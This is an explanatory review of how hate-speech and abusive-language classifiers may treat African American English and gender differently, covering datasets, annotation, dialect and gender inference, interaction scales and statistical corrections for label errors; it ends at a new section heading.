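# Intersectional bias in hate-speech and abusive-language detection: what is known and what remains untested

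## How abuse detection works and what an intersectional effect is

Automated abuse detection uses computer programs to find hateful or abusive posts on social media, in comment sections and in chats. A platform may delete flagged posts, hide them, or pass them to a human moderator. The programs flag some harmless posts and miss some abuse, and these errors can affect some people more than others. Since 2019, several studies have found that classifiers (programs that sort posts into classes such as hateful, abusive or normal) flag posts in African American English (AAE) more often than posts in Standard American English (SAE). AAE is a variety of English that many African Americans use, and SAE is the variety that American schools and news media treat as the norm.

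Far fewer studies examine race or dialect together with gender. In the statistical sense, an intersectional effect exists when the gap between men and women differs across racial or dialect groups. Separate studies of gender and of dialect can both miss it. Judging a claim that a detection system shows such an effect requires knowing where the system's labels came from, what "AAE" refers to in the data, and how the study compared the groups.

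### From a post to a flag

Most detection systems begin with a collection of posts, but abuse is rare enough that examples are hard to collect. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets, depending on the kind of abuse. A random sample of 10,000 tweets might therefore contain as few as ten examples. Researchers instead search for posts that contain words from a lexicon, a list of slurs and other offensive terms.

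The search collects posts from everyone who uses those words, for whatever purpose. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, counted two common lexicon terms in tweets from users whose wording a program associated with either Black or white neighbourhoods. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which some African Americans use in everyday talk, appeared in about 2.25% of the Black-associated tweets and 0.15% of the white-associated ones. For "bitch" the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. A lexicon that includes both words will over-collect African American English (AAE), and nearly all the AAE posts it collects will contain a word that some readers find offensive. The search misses ordinary AAE posts about dinner or the weather, so a model trained on the collection has little chance to learn what harmless AAE looks like.

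Annotators then label the posts. They are usually crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments (Founta and colleagues initially paid five cents for ten tweets). Each annotator sees a post without the conversation around it, and the post gets the label that most of them chose. An annotator who does not know a dialect can mistake banter for hostility. Annotators can also mislabel posts by reading too quickly. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) found that a tweet attacking the team name "Redskins" as racist had been labelled as hate speech. They suspected that coders had skimmed the text and reacted to the slur.

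A model next learns which features of the text go with which label. Older models count words and short phrases. Newer ones, such as BERT, learn first from a large body of general text and then from the labelled posts. Both kinds can learn the annotators' mistakes, and both can rely on a single word as a shortcut. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) illustrates the shortcut with HateCheck, a public set of test sentences in which "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless and "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. Four models from around 2021 correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the insulted group use in a friendly or neutral way. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. The paper attributes the difference to training data, in which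 friendly swearing is common and friendly slurs are rare. That seems plausible, though the test scores alone do not establish it.

A large language model can detect abuse without the training on labelled posts. Its operator instead writes instructions that define abuse and has the model classify each post. Bias can then come from the model's original training text or from the wording of the instructions. Evaluating the model still requires human labels, because its classifications have to be compared with somebody's judgement.

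Many systems score posts from 0 to 1 and flag those above a threshold the operator chooses. The choice affects groups differently. Suppose that harmless AAE posts mostly score between 0.5 and 0.7 and comparable SAE posts between 0.3 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 flags many of the AAE posts and almost none of the SAE posts, while a threshold of 0.8 flags hardly any of either. The scores are equally skewed in both cases, but the skew leads to many wrongful removals only at the lower threshold. Researchers often pick thresholds without much justification. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They concluded that its scores match neither the severity of a post nor the share of annotators who would object to it, and that studies used different thresholds, often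 without reporting them.

### Hate speech, abusive language and three datasets

Hate speech attacks people, or expresses hatred towards them, because of a protected trait such as race, religion or gender. Abusive language is a wider category that covers anything rude, hurtful or insulting, often with profanity, whether or not it attacks a group. Some datasets call it "offensive". This breadth matters for any claim of bias. Founta and colleagues told their annotators that abusive language includes strongly impolite language with profanity that can "show intense emotion". A happy post full of swear words nearly meets that definition, although it attacks nobody. If a platform deletes everything classified as abusive, people who swear among friends lose posts even when the annotators followed their instructions.

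Three datasets recur in the research on race and gender: one built by Davidson and colleagues (2017), one by Founta and colleagues, and one that Mathew, Saha and colleagues presented in *HateXplain* (2020).

| Dataset | Source of the posts | Posts | Labels | Annotators per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Tweets with a term from the Hatebase lexicon | 24,802 | hate speech, offensive, neither | 3 or more |
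| Founta and colleagues | About 70,000 random tweets and 10,000 picked for negative tone and offensive words | 80,000 | hateful, abusive, normal, spam | 5 |
| HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues) | Tweets and Gab posts, found with a combined lexicon | 20,148 | hateful, offensive, normal; also the group under attack | 3 |

For the oldest of these, Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, downloaded the full histories of the 33,458 users they found, and drew 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list. They told coders that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. A majority of coders chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets, "offensive" for 76% and "neither" for 16.6%. Some of the tweets were innocuous because Hatebase lists words such as "bird" and "charlie". The coders tended to call racist and homophobic terms hateful but sexist terms merely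 offensive. Counting only the hate label therefore captures little of the gendered abuse in this dataset, and may produce a quite different gender gap from counting the hate and offensive labels together.

Founta and colleagues wanted a dataset closer to ordinary Twitter traffic, so they gathered 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and kept a large random portion. They then added a "boosted" portion of tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. In trial rounds with seven labels, annotators kept confusing offensive, abusive and aggressive posts, so the researchers merged the three into "abusive" and dropped cyberbullying. When they compared 10,000 tweets from each portion, nearly half the annotations in the boosted portion were abusive or hateful, against about 4% in the random one. Much of the abuse in the dataset was therefore still selected using a word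 list. Of the annotators, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, so few of them can have grown up around AAE. The public release later grew to 91,951 tweets, which is why counts differ between studies that use it.

HateXplain combines 9,055 tweets with 11,093 posts from Gab, a platform known for far-right users. Mathew and colleagues tested 621 crowdworkers in a pilot and kept 253. The dataset contains 5,935 hateful posts, 5,480 offensive posts and 7,814 normal posts, plus 919 on which all three annotators disagreed. Gab supplied 5,227 of the hateful posts, or 88%. Any way of writing more common on Twitter than on Gab will for that reason alone look less hateful in this dataset, and AAE is probably one example. The mixture of platforms is a confounder because it affects both the group a post belongs to and the label it receives.

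Agreement among the HateXplain annotators reached 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mathew and colleagues note that this is much higher than in other hate-speech datasets, which suggests that the task is difficult. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a new model disagreed with the recorded label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in the field reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, about 17% of the whole test set. They reviewed only the disagreements and suspected from the start that the model was right, so 17% is only a rough estimate of the error rate. Errors at close to that rate could still create or hide a difference of a few percentage points between small groups.

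The three datasets also differ in how much AAE they contain. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) ran a dialect classifier over all of them. It assigned 8,099 posts in the dataset of Davidson and colleagues to AAE and 3,534 to SAE, whereas AAE made up roughly a tenth of the posts in the other two. Because the datasets do not give the writers' race or gender, they had to use proxy labels that a program infers from the text, and these introduce their own errors.

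### The systems in use at the end of 2026

Abuse detection now uses a mix of keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models. Newer tools include guard models, which are language models specialised to detect harmful text, such as PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119. Platforms also increasingly use general-purpose language models for moderation.

More capable systems still depend on surface wording. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword lexicon to two current guard models, on harmful sentences and similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished the two less well than individual native speakers did. The study compares languages, so it does not measure a gap between AAE and SAE or between women and men. But its results make it unsafe to assume that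 findings about older classifiers no longer apply.

Many published measurements of bias rely on Perspective API, which is about to close. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists February 2026 as the end of new requests for access and December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. In a support thread titled *Discourse Google Perspective API*, people who run forums on the Discourse software asked about a replacement, and replies pointed them to general language models.

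Studies that used Perspective need careful interpretation. Perspective measures "toxicity", and Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. This differs from hate speech and, to a lesser degree, from abusive language. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving the versions numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A gap between groups measured in 2019 may therefore come from a model that was no longer in use by 2022. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which will let others reanalyse those texts. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new texts, such as a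 sentence rewritten from SAE into AAE to see whether the score changes.

### African American English is not the same thing as race

AAE has its own grammar. In "she be singing", the uninflected "be" means that she sings regularly, whether or not she is singing now. SAE has no verb form reserved for that meaning. AAE speakers can also leave out "is" and "are" in some positions, as in "he tired", but not in others, as in "I know where he is". Several negatives in one clause can express a single negation, as in "I ain't seen nobody". None of these features signals hostility. On social media, AAE also appears in vocabulary and in spellings that follow pronunciation. The vocabulary overlaps with the lexicons, since some everyday AAE words look like slurs to an outsider or a program.

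Not all African Americans use AAE, and not everyone who uses it is African American, as Davidson and colleagues note in their 2019 study. Many people also switch between AAE and SAE depending on the audience. A classifier that penalises "she be singing" will penalise a white teenager who writes it but not a Black lawyer who posts in SAE. A moderator who sees profile photographs could treat two authors differently over an identical sentence, and a study of dialect would not detect this. Maronikolakis and colleagues give the same caution, though they use AAE as a stand-in for race because better data are lacking. Evidence about dialect does bear on race, since African Americans use AAE far more than other people do, but a penalty on the dialect is not the same as a penalty on Black authors.

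### Crenshaw's argument and the General Motors case

The idea that race and gender can combine in ways that separate tests of each miss comes from American employment law. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). The paper begins with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a 1970s case. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. During a later recession it laid workers off by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority system perpetuated the earlier discrimination.

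The court considered the sex and race claims separately. General Motors had employed white women throughout the period, so the judge found no sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate. He dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. They replied that theirs was not purely a race claim. The judge would not let them combine the two claims because he feared this would create a "super-remedy" and a new protected group for every combination of traits. Crenshaw reads the decision as protecting Black women only to the extent that their experience matches that of white women or Black men.

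Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where a car from any direction, or several at once, may cause an accident. A Black woman may suffer discrimination much as a white woman does, much as a Black man does, or through the combined effects of both. Sometimes, Crenshaw writes, she suffers it as a Black woman, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". A statistical test for an interaction is meant to detect this last kind. A result of "no interaction" is not evidence of fair treatment, because the effects of race and gender may simply add up, leaving people who face both the worst off.

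In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of her cases, the court did not allow a Black woman to represent women in general, so she could not use the company's overall figures on women and had to rely on those for Black women alone. There were too few Black women to prove a pattern. Anyone who divides a dataset by both race and gender faces the same statistical problem, because each combined group is smaller than the groups it came from.

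### Measuring the interaction

Suppose that a classifier flags posts at the following rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 1.5 |
| AAE | 8% | 12% | 4 points | 1.5 |

The interaction contrast is the gender gap within one dialect group minus the gender gap within the other. Here it is (12 − 8) − (6 − 4) = 2 percentage points. Comparing the dialect gaps gives the same result, since AAE adds 6 points for men and 4 for women.

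Men's posts are flagged at 1.5 times the rate of women's in both dialects, so the ratio of the two ratios, (12 × 4) / (8 × 6), is exactly 1. There is therefore no interaction on the multiplicative scale, which divides rates, even though there is one on the additive scale, which subtracts them. If both dialect and gender affect the flag rate, the absence of an interaction on one of these scales guarantees an interaction on the other, so a claim that there is an intersectional effect is incomplete without the scale.

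The additive scale suits questions about how many people or posts a system affects. If the separate effects of dialect and gender added up, AAE men would have 1,000 of every 10,000 posts flagged: 400 as a baseline, 400 more for dialect and 200 more for gender. They actually have 1,200. A platform would want to know about those 200 additional posts when asking whom its errors harm. The multiplicative scale suits questions about proportional risk, such as whether being a man raises the chance of a flag by the same factor in each dialect. It can also help when comparing datasets with very different amounts of abuse, where a 2-point gap may be trivial in one and enormous in the other.

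Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses another scale. It compares odds, the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. On that scale, the interaction in the example is about 1.02, where 1 means no interaction. A study that reports "no significant interaction" from a logistic regression may therefore not have determined whether there is an interaction on the additive scale.

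When the gender gap reverses direction between dialects, both scales show an interaction. If the rates were 4% for SAE women, 8% for SAE men, 8% for AAE women and 4% for AAE men, with groups of equal size, women and men would both average 6%, and so would SAE and AAE. Separate tests of gender and dialect would show no difference, even though the classifier flagged two of the four groups twice as often as the others. The additive contrast would be −8 points and the ratio of ratios 0.25. This is the clearest case of the problem Crenshaw's argument warns about, and a strong reason for studies to always report all four rates.

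Sampling error is also larger for a contrast than for a single gap, because a contrast combines the error from four groups rather than two. With 1,000 posts in each group, the 2-point contrast in the first example would have a margin of error of about ±3.2 points, too large to distinguish the contrast from zero.

### Whose identity, and which rate

The identities of three parties can matter when a post is flagged: the author who wrote it, the target (the person or group it is about), and the rater who judges it. For example, a white man may write an insult about Black women that an Asian woman then labels. Intersectional bias raises a separate question for each role, and answering one does not answer the others. For Black women, the questions are whether a system over-flags their own posts, whether it misses abuse aimed at them, and whether they judge posts differently from other raters.

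The identity information in these datasets can be confusing because it does not describe the posts' authors. HateXplain's label "Women, African" records whom the annotators think a post attacks, and the Founta data include a profile of the annotators. A classifier that reads only text can react to an author's identity only through dialect, topic or a phrase such as "as a Black woman". A human moderator who can see the author's profile has more information, as does a language model whose instructions mention the author. Some researchers also simulate raters by instructing a language model to answer as a person of a given race and gender.

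The choice of rate matters as much. A flag rate is the share of a group's posts that annotators or a classifier mark as hateful or abusive, rightly or wrongly. A false positive rate is the share of the group's harmless posts that they mark this way. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 posts and the classifier catches all the real abuse.

| Group | Abusive posts | Harmless posts | Harmless posts flagged | Flag rate | False positive rate |
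|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 950 | 19 | 6.9% | 2% |
| B | 100 | 900 | 18 | 11.8% | 2% |
| C | 20 | 980 | 49 | 6.9% | 5% |

Harmless posts from groups A and B are equally likely to be flagged, even though the two groups' overall flag rates are very different. Groups A and C have the same overall flag rate, but a harmless post from group C is two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one from group A. An interaction in flag rates may therefore reflect how much abuse each group posts, and error rates may differ between groups even when their flag rates are equal.

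The false positive rate is closer to what most people mean by unfair treatment, but measuring it requires reliable judgments about which posts are harmless. The dataset's labels can't provide these when the labels may be wrong. If annotators mistake a friendly AAE post for abuse and the classifier learns to do the same, a test against their labels will count the flag as correct.

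## Assigning race, gender and dialect to posts

Most hate-speech datasets do not record each writer's race or gender, so researchers infer them, usually from the text. As a proxy for race, they use dialect, typically identified with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. For gender, they train a classifier on posts by people whose gender they know. Errors in either label can hide a real intersectional effect or create a false one.

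### From census data to a dialect label

Blodgett and colleagues started with location because they had no list of AAE speakers to learn from. From a 2013 archive of 16 billion tweets, they took the 90 million whose coordinates matched a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To concentrate on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

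For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up the percentages of residents in the census block group it was sent from who were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets. The averages describe the places a person tweets from, and they treat them only as a rough proxy for the person's own race.

The next step is a mixed-membership model, so called because a single tweet can mix the language of several groups. The model has four vocabularies, one for each census category, and each vocabulary gives a probability to every word. A program learns these probabilities by going through the tweets repeatedly and reassigning each word to one of the four. The chance that it assigns a word to a particular group is proportional to the product of two quantities:

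- how common the word currently is in that group's vocabulary;
- (other words in the tweet assigned to the group + 10 × the group's census share) / (other words in the tweet + 10).

For example, an author's neighbourhoods might average 60% Black and 30% white, and the program might be assigning the tenth word of a ten-word tweet. It has so far assigned six of the other nine words to the African American vocabulary and three to the white one. The second quantity is then (6 + 6)/19 for the African American vocabulary and (3 + 3)/19 for the white one, a ratio of 2 to 1. If the tenth word is also ten times as common in the African American vocabulary, the odds in favour of that vocabulary are 20 to 1. After 300 passes, the program averages the assignments from the last 50. The average fraction of a tweet's words assigned to a group is that group's posterior share, the estimate after the model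 has taken the words into account.

The census figures count as much as ten extra words in each tweet. The average tweet in the collection has about nine words, so the author's neighbourhood strongly influences the estimate. Hate-speech datasets, however, usually lack location coordinates. For a tweet of unknown origin, Blodgett and colleagues give the four groups equal starting shares, so the estimate depends only on the wording.

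The researchers checked the labels against what linguists know about AAE because they could not check them against the users' race. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the African American vocabulary as in the other three, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. The habitual "be", a feature of AAE grammar as in "I be tripping", was also about 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with a high African American share as in tweets by users with a high white share.

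This is good evidence that the model finds text resembling AAE, but it does not give an error rate for individual tweets. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, prefer to call the tweets "AA-aligned" and "white-aligned" because the model measures a correlation between words and demographics. That correlation can be weak. The Asian vocabulary included Spanish and other foreign languages, and its shares had a correlation of only 0.29 with the census figures for Asian residents.

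### Choosing a cut-off

The model gives each tweet a share between 0 and 1, and researchers decide how high that share must be for the tweet to count as AAE. Maronikolakis and colleagues count any tweet above 0.5, while Blodgett and O'Connor require more than 0.8. Davidson and colleagues (2019) require an average of at least 0.8 across all of a user's tweets, then count everything that user wrote as AAE. These rules select different people, as an example with two invented authors, each with three tweets, illustrates.

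| Author | African American share of each tweet | Counted: 0.5 per tweet | Counted: 0.8 per tweet | Counted: average of 0.8 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The per-user rule excludes Author B entirely because they switch between dialects, a limitation Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Their rule keeps 1.1 million AA-aligned tweets, fewer than 2% of the collection, and 14.5 million white-aligned ones. Blodgett and colleagues use a similar 80% rule for users but allow less Hispanic and Asian language (under 5% combined, rather than up to 10%). They keep 830,000 AA-aligned tweets and 7.3 million white-aligned ones. The looser limit, a seemingly minor difference, thus coincides with a white-aligned group twice as large and an AA-aligned group a third larger.

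A stricter cut-off can select tweets with fewer AAE constructions. Blodgett and colleagues looked for three such constructions, including the habitual "be", and found them most often in tweets with a share between 0.7 and 0.8. They were rarer above that range, possibly because the tweets are shorter. Blodgett and O'Connor report that 41.7% of all tweets above 0.8 have five words or fewer. One or two distinctive words can give a short tweet a very high share, and a short tweet gives annotators very little context. A study with a high cut-off may therefore be measuring how annotators react to short tweets with distinctive words.

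### Inferring gender from text

Block groups can't be used to infer gender, because women and men live in the same neighbourhoods. Two studies of race and gender together instead trained classifiers to infer gender from text. In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) used public Twitter data with gender labels, reduced each tweet to single words and two-word sequences, and compared three standard algorithms. The best was right 69% of the time when identifying male tweets and 73% when identifying female ones. Guessing would be right half the time if the classes were equally common. Kim and colleagues stress that their labels describe whether a tweet's language resembles that of men or women, not the author's gender.

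Maronikolakis and colleagues trained BERT on tweets whose authors had reported their own gender. They labelled a tweet only when the model's confidence exceeded 0.8. At that threshold, 78.4% of the masculine labels and 79.5% of the feminine labels were correct. These precision figures exclude the tweets the model left unlabelled. Of the 4,177 AAE tweets in the dataset of Founta and colleagues, the model labelled 971 masculine and 787 feminine, leaving more than half unlabelled. The study therefore compares the AAE tweets that sound most typically male and most typically female, which may differ from AAE tweets by men and women in general.

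The published counts are also inconsistent. For the 2017 dataset of Davidson and colleagues, they include 3,157 masculine AAE tweets but only 2,716 masculine tweets in total, so the sizes of the intersectional groups are best treated as approximate.

Neither study gives separate accuracy figures for AAE, although estimates of an interaction depend on them. There is reason to expect lower accuracy on AAE, because the gender model built by Maronikolakis and colleagues had little of it to learn from. Of the 100,000 tweets used to build and test the model, the dialect classifier assigned only 3,755 to AAE. When the researchers applied the model to about 2,000 AAE tweets and to SAE versions written by annotators, dialect barely changed the overall balance of labels. The model labelled 586 of the AAE tweets masculine and 613 feminine, compared with 587 and 601 of the SAE versions. This is somewhat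 reassuring, but the totals could match even if many individual tweets changed label, and they do not measure how many labels were correct.

### How random errors change the gap

Suppose that annotators label 12% of posts by AAE men and 6% of posts by AAE women as hateful. The two sets of posts are the same size, and a gender model classifies 73% of each correctly. The posts it labels male are 73% men's and 27% women's, so the share of them that annotators labelled hateful is 0.73 × 12 + 0.27 × 6 = 10.4%. For the posts it labels female, the share is 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 12 = 7.6%. The true gap of 6 points would be measured as about 2.8 points.

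If errors in the gender labels are unrelated to whether a post is hateful, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (p + q − 1), where p is the share of male labels that are correct and q is the share of female labels that are correct. At the precision Maronikolakis and colleagues report, the multiplier is 0.58, so a 6-point gap would shrink to about 3.5.

Shrinkage alone makes a study too cautious, but an interaction contrast compares two gaps, which may shrink by different amounts. This could happen if the true gender gap were 6 points in both dialects but the model were right 73% of the time for SAE and 60% for AAE.

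| | True rate, men | True rate, women | True gap | Accuracy | Observed rate, "men" | Observed rate, "women" | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 73% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 2.8 points |
| AAE | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 60% | 9.6% | 8.4% | 1.2 points |

The true contrast is zero, but the researchers would report −1.6 points and might conclude that gender matters less for AAE authors. The same error rates can also hide a real interaction. If the true gap were 6 points for AAE and 2.6 for SAE, the measured gap would be 1.2 points for both.

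Errors in the dialect labels reduce the measured contrast further. If dialect labels were right 90% of the time and gender labels 73%, with independent errors and equal groups, the measured contrast would be 0.8 × 0.46, or about 37%, of the true one. Detecting it would take roughly seven times as many posts as with perfect labels. The intersectional groups in the existing datasets are already small, so a null result from them is weak evidence that no interaction exists.

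### When the gender model and the annotators react to the same words

The arithmetic changes if the gender model makes different mistakes on hateful posts than on other posts. This is likely, because profanity can influence both the gender label and the hate label. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten words that best predicted an author's gender in English hate-speech data. The male list includes "idiot", "idiots", "fucking" and the n-word ending in "-a", while the female list includes "adorable" and "yoga". A gender model trained on similar text will tend to label a post containing profanity as male, whoever wrote it, and an annotator may label the same post hateful for the same reason.

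In an invented example with no true gender gap, men and women each write 1,000 AAE posts, and annotators label 90 posts from each group hateful. On the other 1,820 posts, the gender model is right 73% of the time for both genders. On the 180 hateful posts, profanity leads it to choose "male" 80% of the time, regardless of the author's gender. It therefore labels 144 hateful posts and 910 others male, and 36 hateful posts and 910 others female. The apparent hateful rates are 13.7% for men and 3.8% for women, a gap of almost 10 points created entirely by the gender model's errors. The model's overall accuracy is 71%, close to the figures that Kim and colleagues report. If SAE posts contain less profanity, the false gap will be smaller there, and the study will find an interaction between gender and dialect.

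TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, used simulations to show the same contrast between the two kinds of error. When a 72% accurate classifier made random errors in a predictor, the estimated effect shrank towards zero. When a slightly more accurate classifier (74%) made errors that depended on the outcome, the estimate had the wrong sign.

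The dialect labels have a similar weakness. Davidson and colleagues warn that the words their dialect model associates with Black users may also make a post look abusive. Some of the measured association between AAE and abuse labels could therefore come from how the model sorted the posts. Kim and colleagues likewise caution that measurement error could account for their intersectional result, though they consider their much larger racial difference harder to explain by such error.

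### Author data from outside the text

One remedy is to learn authors' identities without using their posts, most directly by asking them. Self-reports would provide the true race labels that Davidson and colleagues call for, but researchers must contact the authors, and those who agree to take part may post differently from those who refuse. People who write abusive posts seem especially likely to refuse. A volunteer sample would also need to be large, because hateful posts are rare.

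Huang and colleagues asked for 16 published Twitter hate-speech datasets, obtained seven, and collected the users' public profiles. Their English corpus has 83,077 tweets by 64,067 users. They used Face++, a commercial program, to estimate each user's age, race and gender from the profile photograph. A swear word in a tweet could not directly affect these labels, so errors in them should behave more like the random errors described above.

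The results differed from those of text-based methods. In this corpus the n-word and "bitches" were among the best predictors of a white author, whereas Davidson and colleagues had found both words more common in Black-aligned tweets. Huang and colleagues see this difference as an advantage of keeping identity labels independent of the text. They may be right, but the two comparisons are not equivalent, because Huang and colleagues combined Black, Asian and Latino users into one "non-white" group and their corpus mixes datasets with different topics. "Feminism" and the operating system "freebsd" were among the top predictors of a non-white author, which suggests that some of the differences reflect the topics of particular datasets.

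Labeling users from their photographs introduces its own errors. Huang and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge the photographs of 50 English-language users, and Face++ agreed with the majority on race for 90% and on gender for 94%. The crowdworkers were also guessing from appearance. If the sample had the same demographic mix as the corpus, it contained only about a dozen non-white women, too few to tell whether Face++ was less accurate for them. That matters because, as Davidson and colleagues note, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that facial recognition systems did particularly badly on darker-skinned women. Such errors could produce a false interaction between race and gender, even though Face++ never uses the text of the posts. Huang and colleagues released the four original racial categories, so a researcher could study Black women and Black men separately, but the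 accuracy of the labels would still be uncertain.

### Correcting the labels with a checked subsample

Statistical correction is another remedy. A researcher establishes the true gender of some authors, measures the gender model's errors on their posts, and uses these to adjust the estimates for the whole dataset. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood adjustment. This method would first estimate how often the model labels a post male, given the author's true gender, the dialect and whether annotators called the post hateful. For each unchecked post, it would then weight both possible genders by their probability. In simulations with 100 to 400 checked cases, it recovered the correct effect on average, even when the predictor's errors depended on the outcome. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values many times and pools the results, also did so, but two other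 methods failed this test.

Naoki Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning, which avoids modelling the errors. The researcher must choose the checked posts at random with known probabilities. Suppose a researcher checks 10% of posts and the gender model gives a particular post a 0.7 chance of having a male author. If the post goes unchecked, its value stays at 0.7. If the researcher checks it and finds a man, the value becomes 0.7 + (1 − 0.7)/0.1 = 3.7. If the author is a woman, it becomes 0.7 + (0 − 0.7)/0.1 = −6.3. The checked values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but the post's average value over repeated samples is correct: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 1 for a man, and 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 6.3 = 0 for a woman. Adding up the values for all posts gives a corrected count of men's posts, and adding them up for the hateful posts alone gives a corrected count of men's hateful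 posts. Dividing the second count by the first gives the share of men's posts that are hateful. The method first dealt with errors in an outcome, but the lecture notes *LLMs for Social Science* say it also works for predictors such as gender, citing a 2024 preprint by Egami and colleagues.

The large positive and negative values make the estimates noisy when few posts are checked. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a related one and found a trade-off between bias and variance at realistic sample sizes. Noise would be a particular problem for intersectional studies. If a researcher checked 400 posts, split equally among four groups, and between 6% and 12% of each group's posts were hateful, each group would have only 6 to 12 checked hateful posts. Checking a larger fraction of the hateful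 posts would help, provided the researcher recorded each post's probability of being selected for checking.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extended the method to cases where the human checkers also make mistakes. An adjudicator reviews a random part of the checked sample, and those decisions are used to correct the rest. Using the noisy labels this way reduced the typical error of estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. Identity is harder to adjudicate than hate speech, because an adjudicator can at least apply a definition of hate speech to the text but cannot establish an anonymous author's gender or race by reading it. Correcting identity labels requires self-reports or some other trustworthy record for a random subsample, and the datasets in common use contain neither.

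TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers and found that 85% reported some measure of the classifier's performance, but only one corrected for its errors. Gender inferred by a newer language model still needs checking. *Large Language Models* (2024), which gives guidance on using such models in economics, recommends collecting validation data and modelling the errors, and strongly advises against using the models where researchers cannot do so.

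### Objections to inferring identity

The people in these datasets posted publicly, but they did not agree to let a program guess their race or gender. A tool that does this for a fairness study could also help a harasser find Black women to target, or let a platform treat users differently by race. Maronikolakis and colleagues warn of misuse, especially against people who already face hateful attacks, and say they predict identities only for research and do not encourage other uses. Wrong guesses can also be harmful. The available gender classifiers label everyone male or female, so they mislabel every non-binary author.

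Huang and colleagues published the tweets with the inferred attributes but withheld user IDs, photographs and coordinates. This reduces the risk that users will be identified, but someone can often still find a public tweet by searching for its exact wording and then attach the inferred race and gender to a named account.

The argument for inferring identity is that nobody can detect unequal treatment of a group without some way of telling who belongs to it. Banning inference would prevent audits of biased systems, although it would protect users from being labelled. The argument is strongest when the labels are accurate enough to reveal the bias. But the gender labels are wrong for about a quarter of posts and there is no separate error rate for AAE, so the people who wrote the posts bear the privacy risk for a result that may be an artefact. Asking a smaller group for their identities,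 with consent, would give better labels and expose fewer people. Researchers could then publish only the rates for each group and delete the individual records.

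## Measuring associations in labelled data and trained classifiers

Once posts have race and gender labels, researchers can compare groups in two ways. They can count how often annotators labelled each group's posts in a dataset as hateful or abusive, or they can train a classifier on the dataset, run it on other posts and compare how often it flags each group's posts. Both comparisons can show whether a gap exists and how large it is, but neither can establish why it exists.

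### Flag rates by dialect alone

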